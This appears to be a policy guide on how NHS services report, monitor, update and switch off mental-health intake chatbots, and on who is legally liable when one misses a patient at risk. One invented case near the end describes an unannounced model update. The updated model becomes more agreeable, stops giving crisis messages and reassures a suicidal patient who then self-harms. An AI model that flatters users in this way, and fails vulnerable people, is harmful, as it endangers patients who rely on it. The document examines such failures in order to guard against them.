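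The service also tells the supplier, which can check whether the chatbot missed similar wording elsewhere. If the chatbot is a medical device, the AI and Digital Regulations Service tells NHS organisations in England to report the incident to the MHRA too. They do this through Yellow Card, the MHRA's scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices. A medical device safety officer supports this reporting and deals with the MHRA and manufacturers. According to *MHRA adverse incident reporting*, a page from the radiologists' society BSIR, over 90% of NHS trusts and social services departments have one. A charity that runs a Talking Therapies service may not, so it should decide before launch who will send the report.

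The supplier must then make its own report to the MHRA. The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* give the deadlines, which run from the day the supplier becomes aware of the incident. The chatbot examples in this table are illustrations.

| Type of incident | Deadline | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 calendar days | A faulty update stops urgent flags at every service |
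| Death | 10 calendar days | A missed patient dies |
| Serious deterioration that the supplier's risk analysis does not cover | 10 calendar days | The chatbot encourages a delusion, a hazard the supplier never considered |
| Any other serious incident | 15 calendar days | A missed patient survives an overdose, and the supplier had listed the hazard |

If the therapist's service tells the supplier on day 14, the MHRA should have a report by day 29. If the trust first investigates for 60 days before telling the supplier, the supplier could report on day 89 and still meet its deadline. Meanwhile, other services would be using a chatbot with the same fault. The trust should therefore contact the supplier before it knows the cause. The supplier cannot wait for a full explanation either, because the MHRA wants a report on time, even if it is incomplete, and the details later.

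These rules came into force in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. The MHRA's *Introduction and scope* explains that a supplier with a product on sale both before and after that date may have to follow two sets of rules. It suggests that it may be simpler to run one system that meets the newer, generally stricter rules. This seems sensible for a chatbot, since it is hard to say when software that changes every few weeks was "placed on the market".

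If a patient dies, the supplier should find out whether a coroner or the police are interested before it does anything that could alter the evidence. An ordinary software update to a chatbot could alter it, so the supplier should save the version, its instructions and the relevant logs before releasing a fix.

### What the supplier has to report and correct

An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to someone's death or a serious deterioration in their health. The supplier only needs to suspect that its device contributed, and the contribution can be indirect. The MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents* describes indirect harm as the most likely kind for software, because people act, or fail to act, on the information it gives them. In the example, the missing flag delayed the patient's care, so the chatbot's contribution was indirect.

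The MHRA has added examples specific to mental health. Its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) describes AI therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions, and incorrect AI assessments that lead to misdiagnosis or inappropriate treatment. Neither example quite matches an intake chatbot that fails to raise an alert. The May 2023 version of the guidance had a closer one, according to a law firm's summary by Rory Trust. *MHRA publishes new adverse incidents guidance for Software as a Medical Device* lists mental health tools that fail to alert healthcare professionals among the reportable incidents.

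The reporting duty also covers near misses. If the Friday clinician had understood the message and phoned the patient that afternoon, the supplier would probably still have to report it, because a similar miss could harm another patient. Read literally, this rule could cover all 13 or 14 misses a year that the example service's clinicians catch. The MHRA advises suppliers to report when in doubt, although a supplier could object that no software recognises everyone and that a miss within its stated error rate is not a fault. The MHRA can also agree to accept periodic summaries of similar incidents once the supplier knows their cause.

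Suppliers must also report a significant rise in incidents above a threshold they set in advance. One example from the MHRA is a diagnostic test that produces more false negatives than its instructions state. Such a rise is hard to establish if the supplier has never stated how often its chatbot misses patients at risk.

A single service would also struggle to notice a rise in misses. Even if the example service eventually found every miss, it would record only 1.5 a month on average. If it investigated whenever it recorded five or more in a month, chance alone would cause an investigation in about 2% of months, but a doubled miss rate would cause one in only about 18%. Ten such services that pooled their figures and investigated at 24 or more misses a month would have about the same rate of false alarms, and would notice the doubling in 88% of months. The supplier is the obvious organisation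 to pool the figures, provided services tell it about every miss.

If a fault could cause death or serious deterioration in health, the supplier must act to reduce the risk. The MHRA calls this a field safety corrective action, and a software update can be one. The supplier must report the action to the MHRA and send customers a notice that doesn't understate the risk, so a release note that mentions "improved risk detection" would not be enough. The supplier normally sends the MHRA a draft of the notice first and can circulate it after five days without a response, or immediately if the action is urgent.

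When a supplier fixes a fault in its chatbot, services still need to know which patients used the faulty version, because those it missed remain in the routine queue after the update. A supplier that hosts its chatbot centrally may see little point in sending a notice, since it can correct the chatbot everywhere overnight. If a fault lasted three weeks, the example service would have about 600 unflagged referrals to reread, which would take 30 to 100 hours at three to ten minutes each.

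### Why people do not report harm

The MHRA commissioned a research firm, Woodnewton, to ask 200 people how they would recognise and report harm from digital mental health products. The participants were adult users and potential users, teenagers, and professionals in health, social care and education. Most users said they would not report suspected harm. They did not know how, expected it to make no difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. Many would stop using the app instead.

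Participants also doubted that they would recognise harm. Mental health fluctuates for many reasons, and people find it difficult to judge their own mood. If an app didn't help, participants tended to assume that it didn't suit them. None of them, including the professionals, thought of Yellow Card without prompting. Submitting a Yellow Card report also doesn't bring people treatment or compensation, so they would be doing it mainly for other people's benefit.

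These discussions were about what people thought they would do, and many concerned apps they had chosen themselves. But, encouragingly for NHS services, users said they would probably tell a professional who had provided or recommended the product. A therapist could ask every patient at assessment whether anything about the chatbot had worried or upset them, and report the answer on the patient's behalf. This would miss patients who never reach an assessment.

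Researchers also report harm inconsistently. The MHRA cites a 2023 review in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in their main results. Incident reports are also lacking for AI note-taking tools. The GP magazine Pulse reported that the MHRA had searched the Yellow Card database and found none. Even if the tools had harmed nobody, users had probably noticed some suspected inaccuracies, which the MHRA also asks people to report.

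The MHRA has edited the Yellow Card website to make clear that people can report problems with digital mental health products, and has published training materials with NHS England. These changes should help people who already suspect the software is at fault, but a patient whose condition the chatbot missed may have no reason to suspect it.

### Finding the patients whom the chatbot missed

Staff learn about a false flag within hours because it leads to an unnecessary phone call, but nothing unusual happens after a missed flag. The patient may get help elsewhere, give up on the service or die before the assessment. If they reach a therapist and describe suicidal thoughts, the therapist may reasonably assume that these began during the wait. Someone would have to go back and read the original conversation to discover the chatbot's mistake.

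Counting deaths and severe injuries is far too slow a way to detect that the chatbot has started missing more patients. In the example service, four or five missed patients a year remain in the routine queue, and one in 50 of them dies or is severely injured, which is about one patient every 11 years. If the chatbot became twice as likely to miss people, there would be one every five or six years. The chance of no such event in the first five years would be 64% at the original rate and 41% at the doubled rate, so an incident log without one is almost no evidence that the chatbot works.

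The service needs signals that appear more often than deaths:

| Signal | How to measure it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk found at assessment but not flagged at intake | The therapist records any urgent risk, and a clinician rereads the original conversation | A disclosure that the chatbot missed |
| Number of flags each week | Count all flags, separately for each software version | A broken connection or a change in the model |
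| Time to contact | Measure from the patient's message to a conversation with a clinician | A pathway that is too slow, even if the software works |
| Drop-out after a risk question | Compare it with drop-out at the questions just before and after | A question that frightens patients away |
| Crisis contact after an unflagged referral | Match referrals each month with crisis team, hospital and death records | Missed patients who never reached an assessment |

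The first signal would take little extra work to collect, because therapists already ask about risk. The service would need to add one box to the record and have somebody reread the conversations. If a conversation contains no disclosure of risk, the patient may have concealed it or become worse later. The service should count these cases separately, since a better classifier would not have found them.

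The weekly number of flags is a crude measure, but it can reveal a problem quickly. The example service averages 29 flags a week, and by chance alone the count would fall below 15 in fewer than one week in 200. If it fell that low outside a holiday period, someone should check the software the same day. A steady count offers only limited reassurance, because the chatbot could be wrongly flagging more people while missing more of those at risk.

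Services can easily misread drop-out rates. Suppose 1% of patients leave at an ordinary question and 3% leave when the chatbot asks about suicide. With 12,000 patients a year, about 240 more people would leave at the suicide question than at an ordinary one. Some of them may be the suicidal patients the question is meant to identify. The service should try different wording and follow up anyone who has left contact details, but it should not remove the question to improve the completion rate.

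Matching referrals with crisis and death records is the most difficult of these checks. It needs a data-sharing agreement, and people who leave early may not have given enough details for a match. But it is the only check in the table that can identify people who left early and later came to harm.

Some services may lack the staff or systems for this work. The *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* show that members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed healthcare providers' ability to monitor AI products after launch, and how to give feedback to people who report incidents. The Commission's call for evidence received 761 responses, and HTN reported that 65% pointed to a need for more work on post-market surveillance. Respondents chose to take part, so this is not a survey of the NHS as a whole.

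### Which changes need a new safety case report

Both standards require the organisation to apply its risk management process to every modification, but it needs a new clinical safety case report only if the change alters the clinical risk. Changing the threshold for a flag, rewording the question about suicide or offering the chatbot in another language would alter that risk, while correcting a spelling mistake in the welcome message normally would not. If the chatbot is a medical device, the supplier must also assess how significant each update is and whether it requires applying for approval again, as the MHRA's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* explains.

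Changes that look minor are difficult to judge. Delegates at a workshop in February 2026 discussed how to define a significant change for AI devices. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which summarises their views and is not official policy, reports that they wanted to judge a change by its effect on patients and users as well as its technical size. They noted that interface changes can affect safety by altering how people behave. Tidying a chatbot's screen could be more dangerous than a large rewrite of its software if users then had to scroll down to find the crisis button.

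The delegates generally considered extending a product from adults to children a significant change, and thought reducing human oversight was likely to be one too. A service can therefore undermine its safety case without changing the software, for example if staff stop reading unflagged referrals at weekends. Changes to the rota should go to the clinical safety officer, as software updates do.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a supplier allows each update to lower sensitivity by one percentage point. After five updates, sensitivity could have fallen from 95% to 90%, and the example service would miss 36 patients a year instead of 18. Each new version should therefore be compared with the version in the original safety case, as well as with the one it replaces.

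### When the underlying language model changes

If a supplier rents a language model, the developer may withdraw the version the supplier tested or change the model without making this obvious. Delegates at the MHRA workshop were unsure how regulators should handle changes that are not clearly visible.

Developers announce the date when they withdraw a model, but the notice may be too short for a thorough test. With six months' notice, the example service could not complete the ten months of silent running needed to collect 300 true cases. Ten services together could collect them in one month, so the supplier should arrange in advance which services will help. If the supplier cannot finish testing before the old model is withdrawn, it should switch the chatbot to scripted questions until testing is complete.

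The supplier can check for unannounced changes by running the same test messages every night. If the chatbot normally flags 285 of 300 messages that describe danger, a fall to 270 would be far larger than ordinary variation, and the supplier would know the next morning. But the model could still become worse at understanding messages that are not in the test. Whenever the chatbot misses a disclosure of danger in real use, the supplier should add a reworded version to the test so that it can catch the same mistake if it returns.

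Each conversation's record should include the version of the chatbot, the language model, its instructions and the threshold for a flag. If one of these is missing, an investigator may be unable to reproduce what happened. The supplier also needs a way to return to the previous version quickly, which it cannot do if the developer has already withdrawn it. A service should ask about this when it receives notice of an update. (Who is liable for a changed model is a separate question.)

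### How approved change plans would work

A predetermined change control plan would let a supplier agree certain updates with its regulator or approved body in advance, then make them without seeking approval each time. According to *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026), the plan sets out which changes the supplier may make, how it will make them safely, and their expected effects, including the benefits.

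UK device law does not yet provide for these plans. The MHRA has published five guiding principles with the American and Canadian regulators, and said then that its own guidance would follow in 2024. The 2026 workshop report still describes that guidance as high level and not yet in use.

An NHS England team has tested the idea on a tool that summarises patients' notes, exploring whether a plan could allow a newer version of the language model or changes to its instructions. Templeman-Coleman, who works on the project, reports that plans and monitoring worked well together, with monitoring used both to trigger an update and to check its results. The team used synthetic data in a test environment. Clinicians can also check a summary against the original notes, but staff would have to read the unflagged referrals to find a missed flag.

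For an intake chatbot, a plan might allow the supplier to adopt a newer version of the same language model if the updated chatbot flagged at least as many test cases as the launch version, both overall and among patients with limited English. The supplier would then run the new version silently before patients relied on it. The plan could not allow changes to the device's intended purpose or changes that raised its class.

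Workshop delegates also thought a plan should exclude any change that the supplier cannot adequately monitor. This condition would be hard to meet for a chatbot. If no service reads unflagged referrals or compares them with later assessments, the supplier cannot monitor the risks the chatbot misses, so the plan should exclude changes that affect risk detection. Plans would probably make less difference to Class I products, since their suppliers do not need outside approval. For either class, the supplier and the NHS service would still have to update their own safety cases.

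### Suspending the chatbot or switching it off

A service should decide before launch what would make it suspend the chatbot, because nobody wants to debate this for the first time at two in the morning. For the example service, reasonable criteria would be:

- Flags are not reaching the patient record, and the backup alert has also failed.
- The chatbot has given a patient at risk a harmful reply, and the supplier cannot prevent another the same day.
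- The language model has changed without retesting.
- The nightly test falls below the agreed figure.
- No clinician is available to review flags at a time when the safety case depends on one.

The duty clinician should be able to suspend the chatbot without anyone's permission. Restarting it should require a recommendation from the clinical safety officer and a decision by top management. If the supplier has to carry out the suspension, the contract must guarantee that somebody there will answer at night.

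Suspending a chatbot also carries risks, because many patients refer themselves when the service is closed and some might not try again if the chatbot is unavailable. Where possible, staff should turn off only the faulty part, for example by stopping generated replies and keeping the scripted questions. They should also read the conversations that were in progress when the fault occurred.

DCB0160 covers decommissioning as well as deployment, so the organisation has to apply its risk management process when it permanently removes the chatbot. It first has to deal with unfinished referrals and unread flags. It then has to find links to the chatbot on GP websites, on crisis pages and in old text messages, because a suicidal patient who follows one should not reach a blank page. People who use a support chatbot every night need notice and another source of help, particularly if they are still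 waiting for a therapist.

Staff may also need preparation, because if the chatbot has asked about suicide for three years, newer administrators may never have screened a referral without it. The service should test the replacement route with a fictional patient before it closes the old one. It should also obtain the conversations and version records from the supplier before the contract ends, since a coroner may later ask about a patient who used software that no longer exists.

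## Who is accountable when a chatbot misses risk

When a missed risk ends in serious harm or death, the patient's family may sue the trust, complain to a regulator and give evidence at an inquest. These processes can reach different conclusions about the same referral because each concerns a different duty.

| Kind of accountability | Who answers | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | The supplier under DCB0129, and the deploying organisation's top management under DCB0160 | NHS England, commissioners and customers | A corrected safety case, or the loss of a contract |
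| Regulators | The supplier, and the organisation providing care | The MHRA and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) | Limits on the product or the provider, or prosecution |
| Civil law | Usually the trust, which may then claim against the supplier | The patient or family, through the courts | Compensation |
| Professional bodies | An individual registered clinician | For example, the General Medical Council or the Nursing and Midwifery Council | Conditions on practice, suspension or removal from the register |

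A trust that fully follows DCB0160 can still owe compensation. Breaching either standard does not by itself entitle a patient to sue, but it is useful evidence of carelessness, because a court will ask what a competent organisation would have done.

The CQC's powers come from the Health and Social Care Act 2008 and its regulations, which require registered providers to give safe care (regulation 12) and to have systems for reducing risk (regulation 17). If a trust left a chatbot's flags unread every weekend, the CQC could issue a warning notice, put conditions on the trust's registration or, in an extreme case, cancel it. It could also prosecute if unsafe care caused avoidable harm or exposed a patient to a significant risk of it. The CQC normally has no such powers over a chatbot company. The MHRA does, but it doesn't regulate the trust's staffing.

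Regulation 20, the duty of candour, requires a provider to tell the patient or family, and apologise, when an unexpected incident in care causes significant harm. The duty is particularly important with chatbots because relatives may not know that the patient had used one.

Coroners establish who died, and how, when and where. The law forbids them to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. If an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must report it to someone with the power to act, who has 56 days to reply. The recipient could be a trust, a chatbot supplier or a national body, so a coroner can raise concerns with all the organisations involved when a chatbot fails to flag a risk.

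### The trust's duty of care and NHS indemnity

To win a negligence claim, a patient has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused the harm. A trust's duty can begin before any clinician is involved. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an A&E receptionist gave a man with a head injury a misleading waiting time. He left and later suffered brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the trust owed him a duty from the time he was booked in, regardless of the receptionist's non-clinical role. A person who completes a referral through a trust's chatbot seems to be in a similar position. The duty is less certain for someone the chatbot turns away as ineligible.

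Two older cases set the standard for clinician negligence. Under *Bolam*, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. *Bolitho* adds that their opinion must have a logical basis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies when clinicians use AI.

These rules are harder to apply to the chatbot itself. Lavy, Munden and colleagues analysed unintended harm in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that the industry-led UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that AI is not a legal person, so a trust can't be vicariously liable for a chatbot as it would be for a nurse. But hospitals also have a non-delegable duty to treat patients safely, so they remain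 responsible even when they give the work to someone else.

The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer for a defect. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* adds that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

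Missing a patient does not necessarily mean the tool is faulty, although the example assumes it is. Every classifier misses some people, and a trust could argue that its chatbot performed as well as a competent human screener. A court would then have to decide how many misses are acceptable, or whether any reasonable system should have recognised this disclosure.

NHS Resolution runs the indemnity schemes that pay such claims. It published *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* on 10 September 2026, the same day as the National Commission's report. The guidance confirms that the schemes cover negligence claims about NHS care involving AI, including pilots run by members of the clinical negligence scheme. A charity that provides Talking Therapies under an NHS contract should therefore check that it is a member. The indemnity still applies if staff use an AI tool without approval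 while treating NHS patients as part of their job. The indemnity does not pay for defending criminal charges of gross negligence after a wilful departure from procedure.

NHS Resolution thinks patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation than the AI developer. This is probably right, since patients know which trust they contacted and may never have heard of the developer.

### Claims against the supplier

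A patient can also sue the supplier for negligence. A company that sells software for finding suicidal patients can easily foresee that a patient might die if the software misses them, so it probably owes those patients a duty of care. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness, for example that the supplier never tested the chatbot on common misspellings. A notice that the chatbot is "not for emergencies" would not be a complete defence, because a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

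A strict liability claim would be easier for the patient because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. The patient would have to show only that the product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect and that this caused the injury. Most people would expect a mental health chatbot to recognise "I am going to kill myself", but perhaps not a private code. If the supplier's advertising promised to flag high-risk patients, that could also count against the supplier.

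However, the Act may not apply to chatbots. The law firm Pinsent Masons says it covers physical products, and a chatbot on a website is not one. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, opened a consultation on product liability on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Under the provisional proposals listed on its *Product liability* page, software and AI would count as products however the customer receives them. The court could presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, unless the supplier disproved it. The proposals also include a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm, which is important here because a chatbot can make someone's illness worse without causing physical injury. The final report is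 due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law.

Until then, a trust might have to compensate a patient without being able to recover the money. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, it can claim a share from a supplier that is also liable to the patient. But if the supplier was not negligent and the 1987 Act does not cover its software, the trust could still be liable under its non-delegable duty and the supplier might owe nothing.

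A contract can close this gap if it includes an indemnity, which is the supplier's promise to reimburse the trust for claims caused by the chatbot. NHS Resolution advises members to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree a clear way of recovering money after a claim. Guidance on AI note-taking quoted by Pulse recommends contracts that set out each side's roles and liability. An indemnity may still not cover the whole claim. If, hypothetically, a claim cost £2 million and the contract capped the indemnity at £500,000, the NHS would have to pay the other £1.5 million. A start-up with no insurance may also be unable to pay what it promised.

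### No court has yet decided a case about an NHS chatbot

No published UK judgment appears to have decided who is liable when an NHS chatbot misses a patient at risk. NHS Resolution acknowledges that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools. No inquest appears to be known for examining an NHS chatbot, but one could have gone largely unnoticed because most inquests do not lead to a published report. The coroners' reports described earlier, on Talking Therapies patients, concerned human assessments and failed handovers.

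According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce's statement concludes that English law can largely deal with these harms without a special liability regime for AI. The statement does not bind the courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive. The likely outcomes of the four invented cases below are therefore predictions from general principles.

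### The chatbot fails to flag a clear disclosure

A patient types "I am going to kill myself this week" to a chatbot on a Tuesday evening. The chatbot doesn't flag the message, the referral joins the routine queue, and the patient dies on Friday.

The supplier had a duty under DCB0129 to verify that its flag worked. The flag missed a very plain sentence, which suggests that the supplier had not verified it properly. The trust had its own duty to check that its safeguards would work in its service. The family would probably sue the trust, which would then claim against the supplier. The supplier would also have to report the death to the MHRA.

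The most important evidence is the conversation and a saved copy of the software version that processed it. Investigators could enter the sentence the chatbot missed into that copy 100 times. If the chatbot missed it every time, the defect would be obvious, and investigators could check the supplier's records to see whether it had ever tested similar sentences. If the chatbot missed it only once, the supplier might argue that this was within the error rate in its safety case, but that argument would be much weaker if the supplier had never given the trust an error rate.

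Suppose a clinician also read the referral on Wednesday and overlooked the sentence. The trust would normally be responsible for both the clinician's mistake and the chatbot's, so the family would not have to separate the two. The trust and the supplier would still have to do so, because the court must decide what share of the compensation each should pay. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not use the "material contribution" approach in AI cases. This approach can help a claimant when several parties each contributed to one harm through a breach of duty, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it.

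The family would still have to show that a flag would probably have saved the patient. If the evidence suggested that a same-day call prevents, say, a hypothetical 40% of such deaths, the claim could fail, because English courts generally do not compensate for losing a less-than-even chance of a better outcome. A call on Wednesday could have helped this patient, but if they had taken an overdose ten minutes after typing the message, only the crisis information on the screen could have reached them in time.

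### Nobody reads a flag for two days

A patient writes to the chatbot at 9am on a Saturday, and it flags the message correctly. Nobody opens the flag until 9am on Monday. On Sunday night the patient takes an overdose and survives with permanent injuries.

The software worked, so the trust almost certainly breached its duties. It owed the patient a duty of care, and DCB0160 required it to put the necessary human review in place. The supplier would share responsibility if it had not told the trust that the software's safety case relied on prompt review, or if the alert had never left the supplier's system.

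The audit log would show when the flag arrived and who opened it. The rota would show whether one person made a mistake or the trust's arrangements were at fault. If a duty clinician was working and ignored the alert, the trust would be vicariously liable. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that employers are liable for staff who act wrongfully while using AI, just as they are in other work. The clinician might also have to answer to their professional body.

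If nobody was on duty over the weekend, responsibility lies with top management, who accepted the risk of having no cover. Their record of that decision would be important evidence for the court and the CQC. The clinician who opened the flag on Monday and phoned straight away did nothing wrong, even though their name is the first in the log.

The trust might argue that many other services also leave flags until Monday. This would be a weak defence under *Bolitho* if the service asked patients about suicide at weekends without considering what to do with the answers. It would be stronger if the chatbot had told the patient clearly that nobody would read the message until 9am on Monday and given them another way to get help.

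The trust's own procedure could also be used against it, because a written four-hour limit makes a 48-hour delay look indefensible. A cautious manager might therefore prefer not to write down any limit, but a court could still find the delay too long, and the trust would then have no evidence that it had considered what delay was acceptable.

### The service removes a risk question

A chatbot asks everyone who gives a positive answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question whether they are thinking of killing themselves now. Many people leave the form at this point, so a service manager has the follow-up question removed. A month later, a patient answers "several days" to the ninth question. Without an answer about immediate danger, staff schedule a call for the following week, and the patient dies before it takes place.

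The trust changed a safety control, so DCB0160 required it to reassess the clinical risk. If it did not, the trust is the main organisation at fault under the standard, and its top management has to explain how one manager could make the change. The clinical safety officer would have to explain their decision if they had approved the change, but not if nobody had told them about it.

The supplier has a good defence if the trust removed the suicide question itself, because the product was not defective when the supplier delivered it. Its position is worse if its own staff removed the question at the trust's request, knowing that its safety case depended on it. In that case, the supplier should at least have warned the trust in writing. A system that lets any manager delete a suicide question with two clicks may also be badly designed.

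Emails, the change request and the hazard log would show who approved the change and why. It would be much harder to establish what the patient would have answered, because the trust had removed the question whose answer could have proved the claim. A court might look at what the patient told friends or their GP that week. It could also consider how earlier patients had answered, but if only 15% of those who ticked "several days" had reported immediate suicidal thoughts, the figure would not help the family much.

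The CQC can act against the trust for exposing patients to risk, without proving that the question would have saved this patient. If the change altered the chatbot's intended purpose, the MHRA might also ask whether the trust had taken on a manufacturer's duties.

### The language model changes without notice

A small company supplies a support chatbot that runs on a language model rented from its developer. One Monday the developer updates the model without telling customers. The new version is warmer and more agreeable, and indirect mentions of suicide no longer trigger the chatbot's scripted crisis message. On Thursday night the chatbot reassures a patient on the waiting list who has been hinting at suicide, and she harms herself.

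DCB0129 makes the supplier responsible for assessing third-party components, so the supplier can't simply blame a component's developer. The trust still has its duty to the patient and would probably face any claim first. It would then try to recover money from the supplier, which might in turn try to recover it from the developer under their contract.

The supplier may find it difficult to claim against the model's developer. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. A developer that knows nothing about the chatbot is therefore in a stronger position than one that sells its model to health companies or has promised this supplier a fixed version. Many standard contracts probably let the developer change the model, in which case the supplier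 accepted that risk when it signed.

The evidence would be the version records, the contract and the supplier's test results from that week. If the nightly test results fell sharply on Monday and the supplier had not responded by Thursday, that would be strong evidence of negligence by the supplier. If the results had stayed steady, the supplier could show that it had taken reasonable precautions. If it had no regular test, it would have to explain why it relied on a component that somebody else could change at any time.

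NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which AI tools and versions they were using at any given time, and the thresholds they use to monitor changes in performance. It considers that these records may be crucial to defending a claim. Patients usually have three years to bring a claim, from the injury or from when they realised its cause. For a 16-year-old, the three years start at 18. If the trust and supplier have deleted the records by the time the patient claims, the Law Commission's proposed presumption of a defect could help the patient.

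### The clinical safety officer's personal exposure

Clinical safety officers approve the safety documents, and top management accepts the residual clinical risk. Officers may look like the people to blame because they signed the documents, but an employed officer who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to pay compensation personally, because the employer is vicariously liable and, in an NHS trust, the indemnity scheme normally pays.

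The greater danger is to the officer's registration. The standards require the officer to be a registered clinician, so a complaint about the safety case could go to their professional body even though they never treated the patient. Misjudging a likelihood in good faith is unlikely to end a career, but it would be far more serious to sign a report stating that clinicians read every referral, knowing they had stopped months earlier. NHS indemnity does not normally pay for a clinician's defence before a regulator, so officers need separate cover from a defence organisation or union.

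Contracted officers should check their cover with particular care. A policy that covers seeing patients may not cover approving software, and the trust's scheme may not extend to a consultancy's work.

Putting advice in writing protects the officer too, especially if it lists what they could not check. An officer who thinks patients are in immediate danger should also tell others, since clinicians have a professional duty to raise safety concerns, and a coroner might ask why they told nobody else.

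### Whether the supplier or the trust manages clinical risk

A clinical expert told NICE that the companies are responsible for managing clinical risk. This seems to contradict DCB0160, under which the trust's top management accepts that risk.

The expert's point is reasonable because only the supplier can examine how the chatbot works or correct it, and a small Talking Therapies service could not test a classifier nearly as well as the supplier could. NICE's experts also noted that safety assurance can be expensive.

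The supplier can't manage the whole risk, though, because it doesn't control the service. In the unread flag case, the supplier could comply fully with its standard and the patient would still be harmed. The expert's statement is best read as a description of the supplier's share of the work. A service that took it literally might not do its own share.

### Human review and the blame for missed patients

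Some clinicians worry about becoming "liability sinks", people who take the blame for systems they do not control. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims and so has an interest in limiting their liability, argues that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to control or reduce the risk. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the organisation objects to doctors automatically being held liable for tools that others developed, supplied or implemented, but does not oppose AI in the NHS.

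NHS Resolution says clinicians should always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. They can check a flag, but when the chatbot misses a patient at risk, there is no flag to check. If the service gives clinicians time to read only the flagged referrals, it cannot fairly blame them for overlooking the others.

A clinician with access to every conversation may still have 33 referrals to read in a day, each with a summary written by the software. A trust could list the clinician as a control in the hazard log and then attribute a death to human error. This would protect the supplier and top management better than it protected patients.

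The main argument for holding clinicians accountable is that patients want a human to remain responsible. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) found strong agreement that professionals should keep responsibility for clinical judgement, and patients expected a clinician to check decisions involving AI. Reviewers might also read less carefully if they knew nobody would ask about their decisions. Clinicians also have some legal protection, because under *Bolam* courts judge them by what a responsible professional would have done in their position, and the NHS normally pays any compensation.

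That protection is incomplete, because a clinician can still face an internal investigation, a professional complaint or having to give evidence at an inquest. It would be fairer to hold reviewers responsible for what they could reasonably have seen in the time available, and top management for giving them that time. Respondents to the call for evidence disagreed about who should be liable when AI contributes to harm. Some named the clinician, some the care provider and others the manufacturer, though many favoured sharing liability according to what each party controls.

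### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group advising the MHRA, agreed at its second meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare, according to the minutes. Its final report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), devotes one of its three chapters to responsibility and safe management across the health system.

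The Commission proposed a model of shared responsibility, in which manufacturers, care providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes several measures to support it:

- Contracts between manufacturers and care providers should set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both sides.
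- The Department of Health and Social Care should bring health organisations together to make sure that patients have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.
- Health departments should develop tools to help providers judge whether they are ready to use a particular AI product. Providers would share their approaches and risk controls in return for access to what others have learned.
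- Manufacturers that break the law should face financial penalties.

The recommendation on contracts is probably the most useful for chatbots. The Commission hoped it would prevent frontline staff from carrying "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without enough support. A contract that set a time limit for reading flags and named the party responsible for weekend cover would settle much of the argument over an unread flag before anyone came to harm. But a contract can also push risk onto the weaker party, since a small charity may have to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers.

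Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition of the "liability sink" problem and its view that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. It was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. That leaves strict liability for software to the Law Commission's slower review.

### How the government plans to act

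On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the timetable:

| When | Planned action |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | The MHRA issues draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| 2027 | The MHRA consults on how to decide whether AI products are devices, and in which class |
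| By spring 2027 | The government publishes a roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations |

The guidance on changes could help with the case of the altered language model if it specifies what a supplier must do when a developer changes a component. The consultation on classes may also affect chatbots, because the Commission was concerned that manufacturers themselves place many AI products in Class I. It thought some of these products might need more oversight before use.

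The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of its AI Airlock. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that this phase will test how to monitor devices after launch. The government is also exploring staged authorisation, which would let the NHS use promising tools earlier under close supervision. For a chatbot, that supervision would have to include reading conversations that were not flagged for risk.

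None of these dates is for a change in who pays or who is held accountable when a chatbot misses a patient at risk. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) tells healthcare professionals that the recommendations could clarify their responsibilities, but the roadmap will have to show who will clarify them and when. A trust that signs a chatbot contract before then can include the time limits, record-keeping duties and indemnity that the Commission's approach implies.

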